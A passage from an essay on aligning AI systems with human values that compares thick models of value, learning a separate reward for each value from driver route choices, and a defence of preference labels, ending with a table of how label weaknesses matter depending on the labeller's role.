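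Writing values down as plain text doesn't solve the problem either. A chatbot with the instruction to be helpful might answer a student's take-home exam, refuse, or explain the concepts and leave the answers to her. A rule against slurs might lead an AI moderator to ban members of a minority who have reclaimed one. Edelman and colleagues therefore propose "thick models of value", which are structured descriptions that limit what counts as a value or norm. There are several ways to set the limits:

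- Exclude aims that are only means to something else, such as acquiring wealth.
- Require that a norm be part of the practice of some real community.
- Ask whether a value remains useful across many people and situations.
- Accept a new value only if it improves on an old one, for instance by correcting an omission.

For the song, such a description could include who uses the slur, to whom, and what it means between them. The chatbot could then treat a lyric, a joke and an insult differently, even though all three contain the same word. To write the description, somebody would have to ask the people who use the word and those it hurts.

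Their main worked example, the moral graph, still depends on people judging which of two values is wiser. They describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. They also compare it to a grammar, which constrains how people express themselves but not what they express. The comparison is too generous because the approach can involve judgments about what matters in a person's life. If someone who grew up poor cares about wealth as a form of independence, an interviewer who excludes it as a mere means has made such a judgment.

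### A separate reward for each value

A more developed technical proposal keeps the rewards but learns one for each named value. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with a driver who cares about efficiency and sustainability and gives efficiency twice the weight. Her scores are negative because they measure time and fuel:

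| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total (2 × efficiency + sustainability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

A driver takes the highway, although the city route is quicker and she cares more about efficiency than sustainability. She would drive through the city if she gave efficiency more than about 2.67 times the weight of sustainability, so this one choice shows only that the ratio is no higher than that. Her choices between other routes would narrow it down.

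The method uses human comparisons to learn what each value means. Experts compare two routes on one value at a time and grade how much better one is. The grades follow the Bradley–Terry formula, but here it gives the degree to which one route is better, not the probability that it is. For efficiency, the city route scores 1/(1 + e^−0.3), or about 0.57, against the highway. Experts need to grade the routes rather than just pick the better one, because the weights a driver gives to the values only make sense if the gaps between routes are the right size. A second algorithm then infers each driver's weights from the routes she takes.

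Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents. In a firefighting scenario with two values, professional caution and saving lives at any cost, it recovered the agents' weights almost exactly. It was less accurate on a road network modelled on Shanghai's. One simulated driver gave sustainability, comfort and efficiency weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67, and the algorithm inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. The inferred weights still reproduced the driver's routes, because roads that save time there also tend to save fuel. The weights therefore cannot be identified from such choices, and the error would matter if, with electric cars, faster routes no longer tended to save fuel.

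The method assumes that somebody has already named the relevant values, that everyone agrees on what they mean, and that people choose rationally by adding up weighted scores. The problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised about mistaken choices therefore also applies to it. A weighted sum also cannot represent someone who would refuse to trade one value for any amount of another.

Even so, the method fits well with Coyne's advice to collect labels for each quality separately. Coyne doesn't settle how a developer should weigh the qualities when they conflict, and this method infers the weights from behaviour. That is enough for a navigation app with one driver, but a chatbot company would have to decide whose weights to use for everyone. As Coyne recognises, designers, evidence or an authorised panel could also settle that question.

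### In defence of preferences

All these alternatives require somebody, often the company, to decide which wants count as values or what a good assistant would do. A user who picks the looser goldfish poem over the couplets is the one who will read it, and she probably knows better than anyone which she enjoys. If the company gives her the couplets because a wiser version of her would appreciate them, she has no good way to object, since it has already discounted her choice. Coyne warns that leaving such decisions to a few designers risks elitism and paternalism.

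People may also be entitled to make their own mistakes. Someone who knows a film is bad and watches it anyway hasn't asked for protection. The objection that people's choices can harm them is strong when a person is misinformed or addicted, but much weaker when they understand the harm and accept it.

Preferences are also relatively easy to collect in large numbers. Clicking on one of two poems takes far less time than an interview for the moral graph, so a company can hear from more people about more situations. Anyone with access to the labels can count them and check whether the company followed them, whereas a claim about what people would want on reflection is much harder to check.

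This defence is strongest when the person choosing is also the person affected, as when a user picks a poem for herself. It is weaker for a contractor who judges answers for strangers, because she is not exercising control over her own life. If the company hired her because she agrees with its designers, her labels don't limit their power. The designers also choose the prompts, the instructions and often the answers she compares. Respecting a father's choices doesn't require a chatbot to refuse his neighbours' questions about contraception just because he disapproves of it. Rules that affect everyone need a fair procedure, which could be a vote by a representative panel.

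### When each limit matters

The known weaknesses of preference labels are therefore more or less serious depending on the labeller's role:

| Weakness | Extending the designers' judgment | Evidence about a fact | Evidence about opinion | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labellers share a false belief | The designers can correct it if they know better | The majority is confidently wrong | The labels accurately record a mistaken opinion | The vote stands, but the panel needed better information |
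| Some labellers click at random | Comparison with the designers' answers exposes them | Enough good labels outweigh them | Opinion looks more evenly divided than it is | Random clicks count as votes |
| Labels omit how much is at stake | The designers can set priorities themselves | The company can't tell which errors are serious | The company can't tell how much the minority minds | Majority rule ignores this anyway, which is hard on a group that always loses |
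| Labellers have malicious wishes | The policy can exclude them | They matter only if they distort judgment | They are part of what the company is measuring | The panel's power needs limits |

Adaptive preferences are hardest to deal with when labellers have authority. Suppose a panel from the village that keeps girls out of school votes that a chatbot should not encourage girls to study, and most of the women on the panel agree. The company can overrule the panel, which would mean it never had authority, or comply and let the women's lack of opportunity determine what their daughters hear. The company could give the panel more information and time, but the women might vote the same way again. It could also set some rights in advance that no vote can remove, such as a girl's right to an honest answer about which schools would take her. Coyne accepts that a panel's discretion can have limits,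 but someone other than the panel would have to choose those rights and justify them to the women who voted.
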